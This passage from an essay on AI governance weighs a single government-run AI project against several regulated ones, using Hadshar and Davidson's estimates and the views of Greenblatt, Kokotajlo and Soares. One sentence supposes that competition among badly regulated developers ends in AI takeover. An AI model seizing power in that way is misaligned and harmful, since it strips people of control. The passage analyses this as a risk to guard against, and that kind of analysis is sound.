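In the table, the number of projects makes almost no difference if the government is good, but 11 points of difference if it is bad. Hadshar and Davidson expect the same government to do well or badly at both running one project and regulating many, so on these numbers allowing several projects works like insurance against a bad government. If the government had an even chance of regulating many projects well, it would need about a 63 percent chance of running one well for a monopoly to be equally attractive. Different numbers could reverse this. For example, a badly run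 monopoly would be safer if competition between badly regulated developers were almost certain to end in AI takeover.

The number of projects can also affect their quality. If a monopoly can abandon its checks more easily than a company with rivals can, a single project that starts in the left column is more likely to end up in the right one, and the number of projects matters more than Hadshar and Davidson's comparison suggests.

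A good arrangement should therefore still work reasonably well when people carry it out badly. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Greenblatt praising Kokotajlo's plan for this reason. Greenblatt thinks that verification and very strong transparency alone would achieve a lot, even if governments got much of the rest wrong. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more doubtful. He expects researchers working with AI to settle on wrong answers about how to make it safe, and governments to press on despite the warnings. On that view, a carefully run project could still fail because nobody involved knew how to make AI safe.
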